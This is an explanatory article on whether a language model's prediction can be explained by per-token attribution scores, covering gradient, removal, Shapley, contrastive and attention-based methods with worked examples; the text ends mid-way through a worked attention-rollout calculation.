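# Can a Deep Network's Prediction Be Understood from Its Input Tokens Alone?

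## What it means to explain a prediction by its tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a score for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of deep network, so many layers of computation lie between the input tokens and the scores. Input attribution methods are meant to explain a single prediction by giving each input token a number for its influence on that prediction. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map, with the influential words in stronger colour. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these displays highlight explanations and says their most common form has one score per token. Developers use them to look for errors and biases. People disagree about whether they explain why the network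 produced its output, partly because of how the network works and partly because of what "explain" can mean.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, represents the text "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as a beginning-of-text marker followed by ten tokens, including the colon. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public web tool for inspecting language models, shows these tokens. The correct continuation is "Austin".

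*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model gets from the tokens to that continuation. The model stores an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. It first looks up the embedding of each input token and uses it in place of the token from then on. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block.

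Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares a vector computed there with vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones. A function called softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights, one for each of those positions, that add up to one. The head then multiplies another vector from each position by that position's weight and adds up the results. A head that puts a large weight on "Dallas" while processing "is" brings information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, where the model needs it to predict the next token.

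A feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the non-linear function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running sum at its position, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the running sum at the final position by one more matrix. The result is a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary; softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a program samples the next token from them. If one sets aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole prediction fits on a line:

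logits = (e + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + …) × W

Here e is the embedding of the last token, and a₁ and f₁ are what the first layer's attention and feed-forward blocks add at the final position. The terms for later layers are defined the same way, and W is the final matrix. The sum is over parts of the model, though it is easy to mistake for a sum over tokens. The embedding e is the one for "is" and contains no information about Dallas. Any effect of "Dallas" on the prediction of "Austin" comes through the a and f terms, where it is mixed with the effects of the other words.

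As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, attention weights are at best a partial explanation of a prediction. They assign numbers to the connections between tokens, which indicate where information may flow, but they often don't show what that information is, how the model transforms it or whether the prediction depended on it.

### A model that token scores explain completely

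Some models do add up token by token. Suppose a classifier of film reviews knows three words and has a weight for each: −1 for "not", +2 for "good" and +0.5 for "film". It counts the words, multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means a favourable review. For "not a good film" the sum is

−1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5

and the classifier calls the review favourable. The prediction is wrong, and the three numbers explain exactly why: "not" weighs too little to offset "good". They also settle every question about other reviews. Without "good" the total would be −0.5; with a second "good" it would be 3.5. No further fact about the classifier remains to be found.

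Input attribution is an attempt to apply this standard to deep networks. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the researchers who devised the integrated gradients method, starts from the same practice of multiplying each feature's weight by its value. These products add up to the entire prediction, apart from a constant.

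If the classifier also subtracts 4 whenever "not" and "good" both occur, "a good film" still scores 2.5, and "not a good film" correctly drops to −2.5. But "good" no longer makes a fixed contribution. It raises the score of "a film" from 0.5 to 2.5 and lowers the score of "not a film" from −0.5 to −2.5. Scoring each word by deleting it from the full review gives −5 for "not", −2 for "good" and +0.5 for "film". These add up to −6.5 instead of −2.5 because deleting either "not" or "good" removes the whole penalty, so the sum counts it twice. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, a rule from game theory, restore the correct total by dividing the penalty between the two words, but that division comes from the attribution method and not from the classifier.

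Such dependence occurs throughout a transformer. An attention head multiplies a vector that depends on tokens by a weight that also depends on several tokens, and because the weights add up to one, an extra word takes weight away from the rest. A ReLU in a feed-forward block lets a number through or sets it to zero depending on everything added to the running sum so far. Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where a model must judge a claim against a piece of evidence. The highest-scoring tokens could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". But the match between the "Rodney" in the claim and the "Rodney" in the evidence is what supports the verdict, and a separate score for each occurrence cannot express that match.

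### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why a model predicted "Austin" may want to know which tokens mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats input attribution as the answer to this question. Its method replaces each token with a learned stand-in for an absent token and measures how much the output changes. For the Dallas sentence, we would expect high scores for "capital", "state" and "Dallas".

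Or the person may want to know what the model would do with another text, such as whether it would answer "Sacramento" if "Oakland" replaced "Dallas". This is a question about counterfactual behaviour, the output under a stated change to the input. A high score on "Dallas" suggests that the answer would change, but it doesn't indicate what the new answer would be.

The question may instead concern the steps the model takes. A model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it could directly associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". Both routes might give the tokens much the same scores. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers report finding the two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024, with an intermediate step that they could see and manipulate. They traced it with a method,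 described in *Circuit Tracing*, that follows individual computational steps through a more readable approximation of the model.

An account of a network's steps has to meet a stricter test than agreement on the final answer. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require that each step match what the corresponding part of the network computes, and that substituting the step for that part almost never change the output. They trained a small transformer to decide whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. According to their analysis, its first layers sort the formula into clauses, and its later layers evaluate the clauses under different assignments of true and false to the variables. A heat map over the symbols of one formula could be perfectly accurate without showing this procedure.

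In the three-word classifier, a single table of weights is enough to answer all of these questions, which may be why people conflate them for deep networks too. Researchers have not settled the boundaries between the questions either. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, separates how a model transforms inputs into outputs from why it made a given decision and why the decision would differ for a different input, and classifies feature-scoring methods under "how". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, hold that these methods identify which inputs matter but leave out the computations that link inputs to outputs. Karimi's label fits a linear model, where the scores are the computation, but the survey's description is more accurate for a transformer.

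### Whether the tokens determine the output

Once training has fixed the weights, a transformer is a function from token sequences to logits. Palumbo and colleagues accordingly treat a network as a program without side effects, one that only turns inputs into outputs. The same tokens give the same logits, and randomness is involved only afterwards, when a program samples the next token. In this sense the input still determines the prediction, and everyone in the debate can accept this.

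The input text determines the prediction only together with the network's weights. A different network might continue the same sentence with "Houston", and nothing in the sentence would account for the difference. An explanation therefore has to convey something about the function the network computes as well as the text it received. But presenting the entire function would not explain the prediction either. Anyone can call the embeddings the network's representations and the forward pass, the full run of calculations from input to output, its algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this trivial because it leaves open what the embeddings represent and what procedure the calculations carry out. The editor's note to the Unofficial Google Data Science post similarly says that causes are far from obvious in a complex system even when the relation between inputs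 and outputs is fully known and deterministic. Researchers disagree about whether n numbers, computed for one input, preserve enough of the function to amount to understanding.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map can look sensible and still misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often merged. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. They describe a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because one that looks odd would put the judge on guard.

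An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model, so its usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat maps, distrust the others, and do better at their task, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decisions. Sun treats this kind of usefulness as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

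Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that people who take a heat map to be faithful assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. The three-word classifier satisfies it exactly, but the added rule about "not" and "good" violates it. They would not discard every method that fails on some input, because any explanation simplifies and a critic can always find a counter-example. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. A heat map method could then be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

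### Two positions

On one view, token scores give many people the explanation they need. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) starts with the person asking for the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and a regulator wants to know whether a foreign place of birth raised the estimated risk. Both can find their answer in the features of the world that the inputs stand for, without looking inside the system. Zednik illustrates this with a probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. A heat map that highlighted the clouds would have exposed the fault without any study of the layers. Barez and colleagues agree with much of this, noting that input attribution scales well, works at the level of single tokens, and helps with debugging and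 a first audit. Zednik also points out that the approach works when the highlighted parts together form something a person can recognise, but networks often pick up patterns that nobody has a name for.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a prediction must include how the model computed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish input attribution, which identifies the inputs with the most influence on the output, from mechanistic analysis, which examines the internal computations and intervenes on them to establish what causes what. Two models can behave identically on every test, they argue, while one relies on a robust rule and the other on a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar text. Scores that depend only on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish such models. They therefore consider mechanistic analysis necessary for verifying how a behaviour arises, for showing that a model lacks some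 ability, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. The inventors of integrated gradients acknowledge in their post that their formulation of the problem leaves out the logic by which a network combines features. But mechanistic analysis takes substantial resources and is often incomplete, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and a diagram of a network's internals can also omit that logic. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges that its own attribution graphs record how strongly one part of a network affected another but do not give the function that connects the two.

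## Scoring tokens by gradients and by removal

Input attribution begins by choosing a single number to explain, such as the logit of "Austin" after the sentence about Dallas. This number, F, is a function of the input. There are two common ways to measure how much F depends on a token. Gradient methods measure how fast F changes when the token's embedding changes very slightly. Removal methods take the token away and measure how much F changes.

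### Slopes at the input

The gradient of F contains one slope for each number in the input, which is the rate at which F changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. One backward pass computes all the slopes by applying the chain rule from the output back to the embeddings. Each token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, each with its own slope, so a further rule has to reduce these slopes to one score per token.

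The gradient norm is the length of the vector of slopes for token t, whose embedding is xₜ:

gradient norm = ‖∂F/∂xₜ‖

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, prove that this length sets the largest change in F that a tiny nudge of fixed size to the embedding can cause. A length is never negative, so the score cannot separate a token that favours "Austin" from one that counts against it. Input times gradient keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its slope and adds up the products:

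input × gradient = xₜ · ∂F/∂xₜ

In the three-word film classifier, the inputs are word counts and the slopes are the weights, so multiplying each input by its slope gives that word's exact contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat a deep network's gradients as the counterpart of a linear model's coefficients, and so consider the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point for attribution.

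The trouble is that a slope describes a curved function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and f is 0. Then f rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, after which the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline (the neutral input used for comparison) is x = 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused this change. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient norm and input times gradient are both 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

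### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients to avoid this. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and collects the slopes on the way. For the i-th number in the input, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is simply the average slope along the line. In the example the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. For text, one adds up the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get the token's score. A program approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points, for which Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough.

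They first looked for an empirical test of attribution methods, but found none that could tell a bad method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the data. So they wrote down axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, and used them to arrive at their method.

Plain gradients break the sensitivity axiom in the example. This axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Completeness is stronger and requires that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). When only one feature differs, completeness gives it the entire change, so sensitivity follows. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness because adding up a function's slopes along a path recovers the function's total change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets us interpret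 each score as a contribution to that change.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they are built differently. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not meet it, because they pass the output score backwards through the layers using differences over finite steps instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not hold for such differences in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that the scores might otherwise carry information about the architecture. Someone who wants to know the steps a model took may not consider this a fault, since those steps are part of the implementation.

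Sundararajan and colleagues add three more axioms. An input that the function ignores must score zero. If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores, a property called linearity. Two inputs that can be swapped without changing the function must score the same if they have equal values in the text and equal values in the baseline. Each path from the baseline to the input defines an attribution method. According to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, these path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the rule about ignored inputs. The straight line is the only single path that also satisfies the rule about interchangeable inputs.

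### What a baseline means for words

For images, a black picture is an obvious candidate for a neutral input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings. But a reader would not recognise a zero vector as a blank, and a network won't necessarily treat it as one.

The choice of baseline matters because completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), so changing the baseline x′ changes the total. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several alternatives to zeros, including the average input, samples from the training data and, for a sentence, a paraphrase. With a baseline of zeros, the word "capital" gets credit for being in the sentence at all, whereas with a paraphrase that uses "seat of government" instead, it could get credit only for the choice of words.

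Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the output is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up F(x) itself. The probability of "Austin" easily meets this condition, since it is tiny for most inputs. A logit, however, has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Another problem is that the path passes through vectors the model never received in training. Tokens are discrete, and there is usually no word halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "Dallas". In the saturation example, the entire score of 1 comes from inputs between 0 and 1. If real text only ever produced the values 0 and 2, nothing in training would have controlled what the function does in between, yet the method would rely on it. This is harmless with one input, because completeness fixes the score. With several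 tokens, completeness fixes only the sum, and each token's share depends on the network's behaviour at points that match no text. Sanyal and Ren, whose work Liu and colleagues cite, adapted the path to the discrete embeddings of language models for this reason.

Despite its better axioms, integrated gradients did not rank tokens better than input times gradient in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took passages whose last word depends on distant context, replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct last word fell. On Google's Gemma-3 1B, their summary measure of this fall was 0.64 for integrated gradients and 1.56 for input times gradient. On Meta's LLaMA-3.2 3B it was 0.67 and 1.12, and on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the methods were about equal. Zeroing tokens is a crude test, but it provides no evidence that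 fixing saturation in principle makes the scores more accurate for language models.

### Taking tokens away

Removal needs no calculus, and the simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one token at a time:

scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x without token i)

Removing a token can mean deleting it, so that the text closes up, or replacing it with a zero vector or a marker for an unknown word. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of at least 25 attribution methods that delete or replace parts of the input.

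Leave-one-out fails when two words do the same job. Imagine a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb" and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when it is absent. The classifier is then

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

which is the saturating function again, with a + b in place of x. For a review with both words, a + b = 2. Deleting "great" leaves "superb", the output is still 1, and "great" scores 1 − 1 = 0. "Superb" scores 0 for the same reason. The slopes are 0 too. These scores leave the prediction without any cause, although deleting both words would reverse it. Integrated gradients, with both words absent as the baseline, give each word ½, because the slope for each is 1 over the first half of the path.

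This kind of redundancy may help explain why deleting a single token has so little effect on real classifiers. Pham and colleagues deleted one token from each test example and measured the accuracy of classifiers built on BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. On sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell 3.5 percentage points from about 88%. On a question-answering task with roughly 300 tokens per example, it fell 1.1 points.

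LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many tokens at once. It makes a large number of copies of the text, masks a random selection of tokens in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear function to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps token i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the weights that minimize the squared differences between g and the model's outputs, usually counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weight wᵢ is the score of token i. LIME thus approximates the network near one text with something like the three-word classifier.

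The two-word classifier has only four masked copies: both words present, either one alone, and neither. Its outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four copies count equally, the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, so LIME gives each word a score of one half. This fit is off by 0.25 on every copy. For the actual review, which has both words, g is 1.25 while the classifier's output is 1.

When Pham and colleagues applied LIME's masking, which removes half the tokens on average, accuracy fell by 16.4 points on the film-review sentences and by 17.9 points on the question-answering task. So LIME reveals changes that single deletions miss, but its masked texts no longer resemble normal language.

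### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. For attribution, the tokens enter an empty text one after another, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Since the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. Written as a sum over sets of tokens, the score is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

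The sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of tokens in S, n is the number of tokens in the text, and v(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present.

In the two-word classifier, if "great" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding "superb" then changes nothing. In the opposite order, "superb" raises the output and "great" changes nothing. Each word therefore scores an average of one half, and the scores sum to the output of 1. For "not a good film" and the classifier that subtracts 4 when "not" and "good" occur together, "not" changes the total by −1 if it is added before "good" and by −5 if it is added after, so it scores −3. "Good" changes the total by +2 or −2, so it scores 0. With +0.5 for "film", the scores sum to the correct total of −2.5. But the zero for "good" is hard to interpret on its own, since adding the word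 changes the total substantially in either order.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree, even though both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assign the full change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

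Computing a Shapley value also requires deciding what v(S) means for a network that expects a complete text. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices. An absent token can take a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from a reference collection without regard to the remaining words, or a value drawn from those that are likely given the remaining words. The last two choices produce the same scores only if the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

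The three families overlap. A linear fit like LIME's yields the Shapley values if the masked copies are weighted in a particular way, and a method called KernelSHAP is based on this result. In practice, however, different settings and methods often lead to different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because choosing a method means choosing a set of assumptions. This is persuasive for a case like min(x₁, x₂), but less so for the two zeros that leave-one-out gives "great" and "superb", which would mislead anyone who took them to mean that neither word had any effect.

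### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Deleting a word often leaves an unnatural sentence, so some researchers fill the gap with words that fit. Input marginalisation, which Pham and colleagues examined, uses BERT to estimate how likely each candidate word is to fill the gap. It runs the classifier with each candidate and averages the outputs, weighted by those likelihoods. The deleted word's score is the difference between the original output and this average, both expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

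The sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" comes from a task in which a classifier must decide whether two sentences contradict each other. With "hot" missing, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose that the classifier's output for the correct label is 0.9 with "hot" and would drop to 0 with any other word. The weighted average is still 0.9997 × 0.9, or about 0.8997, so the score is practically zero. The classifier's output depends heavily on "hot", but the score doesn't show this because the average gives almost no weight to other words.

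To check that the near-zero scores did not depend on the classifier, Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of its final layer three times. The scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each time. Such predictability is not rare. Across three datasets, BERT correctly guessed the missing word between 49% and 65% of the time, and when it did, it gave that word an average probability of at least 0.81. Apart from measures that favour one of the methods by construction, they found no evidence that input marginalisation works better than deleting the word. Filling in masked words with likely replacements did give LIME a small but consistent improvement when they retrained classifiers without the highest-scoring words, perhaps because LIME masks many more words at once.

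Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to generated text without a second model. Their score for token i of a prompt is

Aᵢ = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

To get the lower probability, they put every token in the vocabulary at position i, compute the probability of the original response each time, and average the results according to how well each candidate fits the rest of the prompt. A language model that predicts from left to right doesn't directly provide that fit, because it has only been asked about the next token and not about one in the middle. Bayes' rule supplies it:

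fit of a candidate ∝ P(candidate | text before it) × P(text after it | text before it and the candidate)

The model computes both factors during normal operation. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline, mask or number of samples, and the score covers a whole response instead of one token. The score is negative when other words in the prompt would have made the response more likely. In a question about a space probe, the prompt began with "Passage:", which LLaMA-3.2 1B split into two tokens. The second, "age", had a negative score, and the model's top replacement was "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model's muddled answer became coherent.

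Predictable tokens get near-zero scores here too. Shilpika and colleagues don't regard this as an error, since the other words already convey what the token would add. They pair each score with the token's entropy, a measure of how many different words could plausibly replace it. Among tokens with near-zero scores, entropy separates those that the context implies, which have low entropy, from those that could be almost anything without affecting the response, which have high entropy. This distinction is useful, but it does not answer Pham and colleagues' objection, because a model may depend heavily on a word that its context also implies. The evidence so far is also narrow, with seven prompts and eight models of under two billion parameters each.

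### Why this token and not that one

All these methods explain whichever F the user picks, and the logit of one token is often a poor choice. A logit can rise because every logit rises, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Contrastive scores avoid this by explaining a difference between two logits:

F = logit("Austin") − logit("Houston")

Anything that raises both logits equally leaves their difference unchanged. The difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it directly measures how likely the model makes one output relative to the other.

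Suppose that removing "Dallas" lowers the logits of "Austin" and "Houston" by 3 each, while removing "capital" lowers "Austin" by 4 and "Houston" by 1. For "Austin" alone, "Dallas" scores 3 and "capital" scores 4. For "Austin" against "Houston", "Dallas" scores 0 and "capital" scores 3, because "Dallas" supports both Texas cities equally and "capital" favors "Austin". If the alternative were "Sacramento", the ranking of the two tokens might well reverse. A contrastive score explains a narrower fact than an ordinary score does, and its user has to name the alternative.

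Contrastive scores are easy to compute. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, input times gradient and integrated gradients all satisfy the linearity axiom, so one can subtract the scores for "Houston" from those for "Austin". For gradient norms, one must subtract the gradients before taking the norm, because subtracting two norms does not give the norm of the difference.

*Jacobian Scopes* puts the choice of F into a general form. Let y be the vector at the final position after the last layer, from which the model computes its logits, and let Jₜ be the table of slopes of every number in y with respect to every number in the embedding of token t. The score is

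influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where v is a direction in the space of y that the user selects. Liu and colleagues propose three. Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of the model's final matrix, which makes the score the gradient norm of that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole probability distribution. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. A longer y makes all the differences between logits larger, so these scores indicate which tokens affect the model's confidence.

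Contrastive scores fit into this scheme if v is the difference between the rows for "Austin" and "Houston". Fisher Scope takes its direction from the leading eigenvector of the matrix Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p holds the probabilities and each row of W belongs to one vocabulary token. When nearly all the probability lies on two tokens, this eigenvector points along the difference between their rows, so Fisher Scope reduces to a contrastive score. With many candidates, it has an advantage over a two-token contrast. Liu and colleagues had a LLaMA-3.2 model translate a line of Dante for which its probability was divided among several phrasings, and the influence spread over the source phrase instead of following one arbitrarily chosen word.

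In Liu and colleagues' zeroing experiment, Fisher and Temperature Scope mostly matched or beat methods that explain the correct token's logit, even though neither uses that token. Liu and colleagues infer that influence on the whole distribution is the better guide to what drives a prediction, but the results only partly support this. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, the measure was 1.32 for both Fisher and Temperature Scope and 1.30 for Semantic Scope, and Temperature Scope did clearly worse than input times gradient when Gemma-3 4B translated from German. All three scopes are also still slopes at a single point, so they would again give 0 for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

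### What the scores cost

Whether a method is practical often depends on how many times it has to run the model. The table compares the methods for a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of size V. The example uses a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 24 tokens, which is the average length in one of Pham and colleagues' datasets.

| Method | Model runs | With n = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, input × gradient, Jacobian Scopes | one forward, one backward | one of each |
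| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 20 to 300 of each |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | 25 |
| LIME | one forward per masked copy | 1,000 in Pham and colleagues' tests |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ forward | about 16.8 million |
| Shapley values, sampled | about n forward per order | about 24 per order |
| Probabilistic attribution | about n × V forward | about 1.2 million |

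Exact Shapley values are therefore impractical to compute for all but the shortest texts, so programs usually estimate them from a sample of orders. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most likely replacements, which would considerably reduce the computation needed for probabilistic attribution.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Input times gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients, with only 16 steps, took 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, a removal method that blanks out one token's representation at a time inside the model, took 45.2 seconds. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, took 0.32 seconds.

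Grad-ELLM gets its speed by applying the idea of input times gradient inside the attention blocks. The output of an attention head is already a weighted sum over positions. Grad-ELLM computes the slope of the predicted token's logit with respect to this output and multiplies it by each position's term in the sum:

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c (∂logit/∂o_c) × λᵢ × vᵢ,c )

Here o is the output of the attention block at the last position, λᵢ is the weight on position i, vᵢ is the vector from that position, and c runs over the numbers in these vectors. The ReLU discards negative contributions. Grad-ELLM then sums the results from a chosen number of layers. In a negative review containing "very little positive", it highlighted the whole phrase, while other methods tended to highlight "positive" or words near it.

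Huang and Chan blanked out tokens at random, with a higher chance for those with higher scores, and measured how much the model's output changed. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models they tested, but on one of them its lead over the runner-up, DeepLIFT, came entirely from a single question-answering dataset. They also chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using the same kind of measure, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage. When they kept the high-scoring tokens and blanked out the rest, no method was clearly best.

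Hᵢ is hard to interpret as the contribution of token i for two reasons. First, because softmax tends to concentrate the weight on a few positions, Grad-ELLM replaces the weights the head actually used with similarities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Second, the vector vᵢ belongs to a position rather than a token, and after the first layer it also contains information that attention has brought from earlier tokens. A high score in the twentieth layer at the position of "is" could therefore be due largely to "Dallas".

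## Following each token's contribution through the layers

Several methods trace how information from different tokens mixes inside a transformer, either from the embeddings to the logit or in reverse, but still report one score per token. They grew out of the simpler practice of reading attention weights as scores.

### Attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights anyway, so they look like ready-made scores.

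But an attention weight doesn't measure the size of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum, which is shorter than the vector of length 0.5 added by a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. And after the first layer, the vector at the position of "Dallas" also contains information from earlier words, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on those words.

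In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how quickly attention weights stop reflecting each token's effect on the prediction. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the verb must agree with "key". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and compared the effect on the correct answer with the token's attention weight. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

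### "Attention is not explanation"

The best-known criticism of attention weights came a year earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the weights agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and whether different weights would change the prediction. For the second question, they shuffled the attention weights of trained classifiers, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost the same. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found that the weights mostly did not agree with the other measures, and that changing them mostly did not change the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different heat maps fit the same prediction, it is hard to see why the original one explains it.

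In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter separate this argument's demand that attention be consistent with other measures of importance from its demand that attention be exclusive, meaning that no alternative weights give the same output. They held that the results did not rule out an explanatory role for attention. Exclusivity seems too much to ask. If two positions hold nearly identical vectors, a head can shift weight from one to the other with almost no change in its output, but the original weights are still the ones the model used.

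The findings also depended on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that a search for alternative weights failed on question-answering and inference datasets. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute largely concerned encoder models, which read a whole text at once and were used here to label it, rather than models that generate text. Most later methods are based on the view that raw weights are not enough, and add some of the information the weights omit.

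### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout deals with mixing. It averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each sending position. Since the residual stream also carries every position's old vector forward, rollout gives the old vector and the attention output half the credit each:

A = ½W + ½I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives each input token's share in each position of the final layer.

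Take the two tokens "not good" in a model that reads from left to right and has two layers. The first position can attend only to itself. With a semicolon between rows, suppose the weights are

W₁ = [1, 0; 0.6, 0.4] and W₂ = [1, 0; 0.2, 0.8]

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

A₁ = [1, 0; 0.3, 0.7] and A₂ = [1, 0; 0.1, 0.9]

and the product is

A₂A₁ = [1, 0; 0.37, 0.63]

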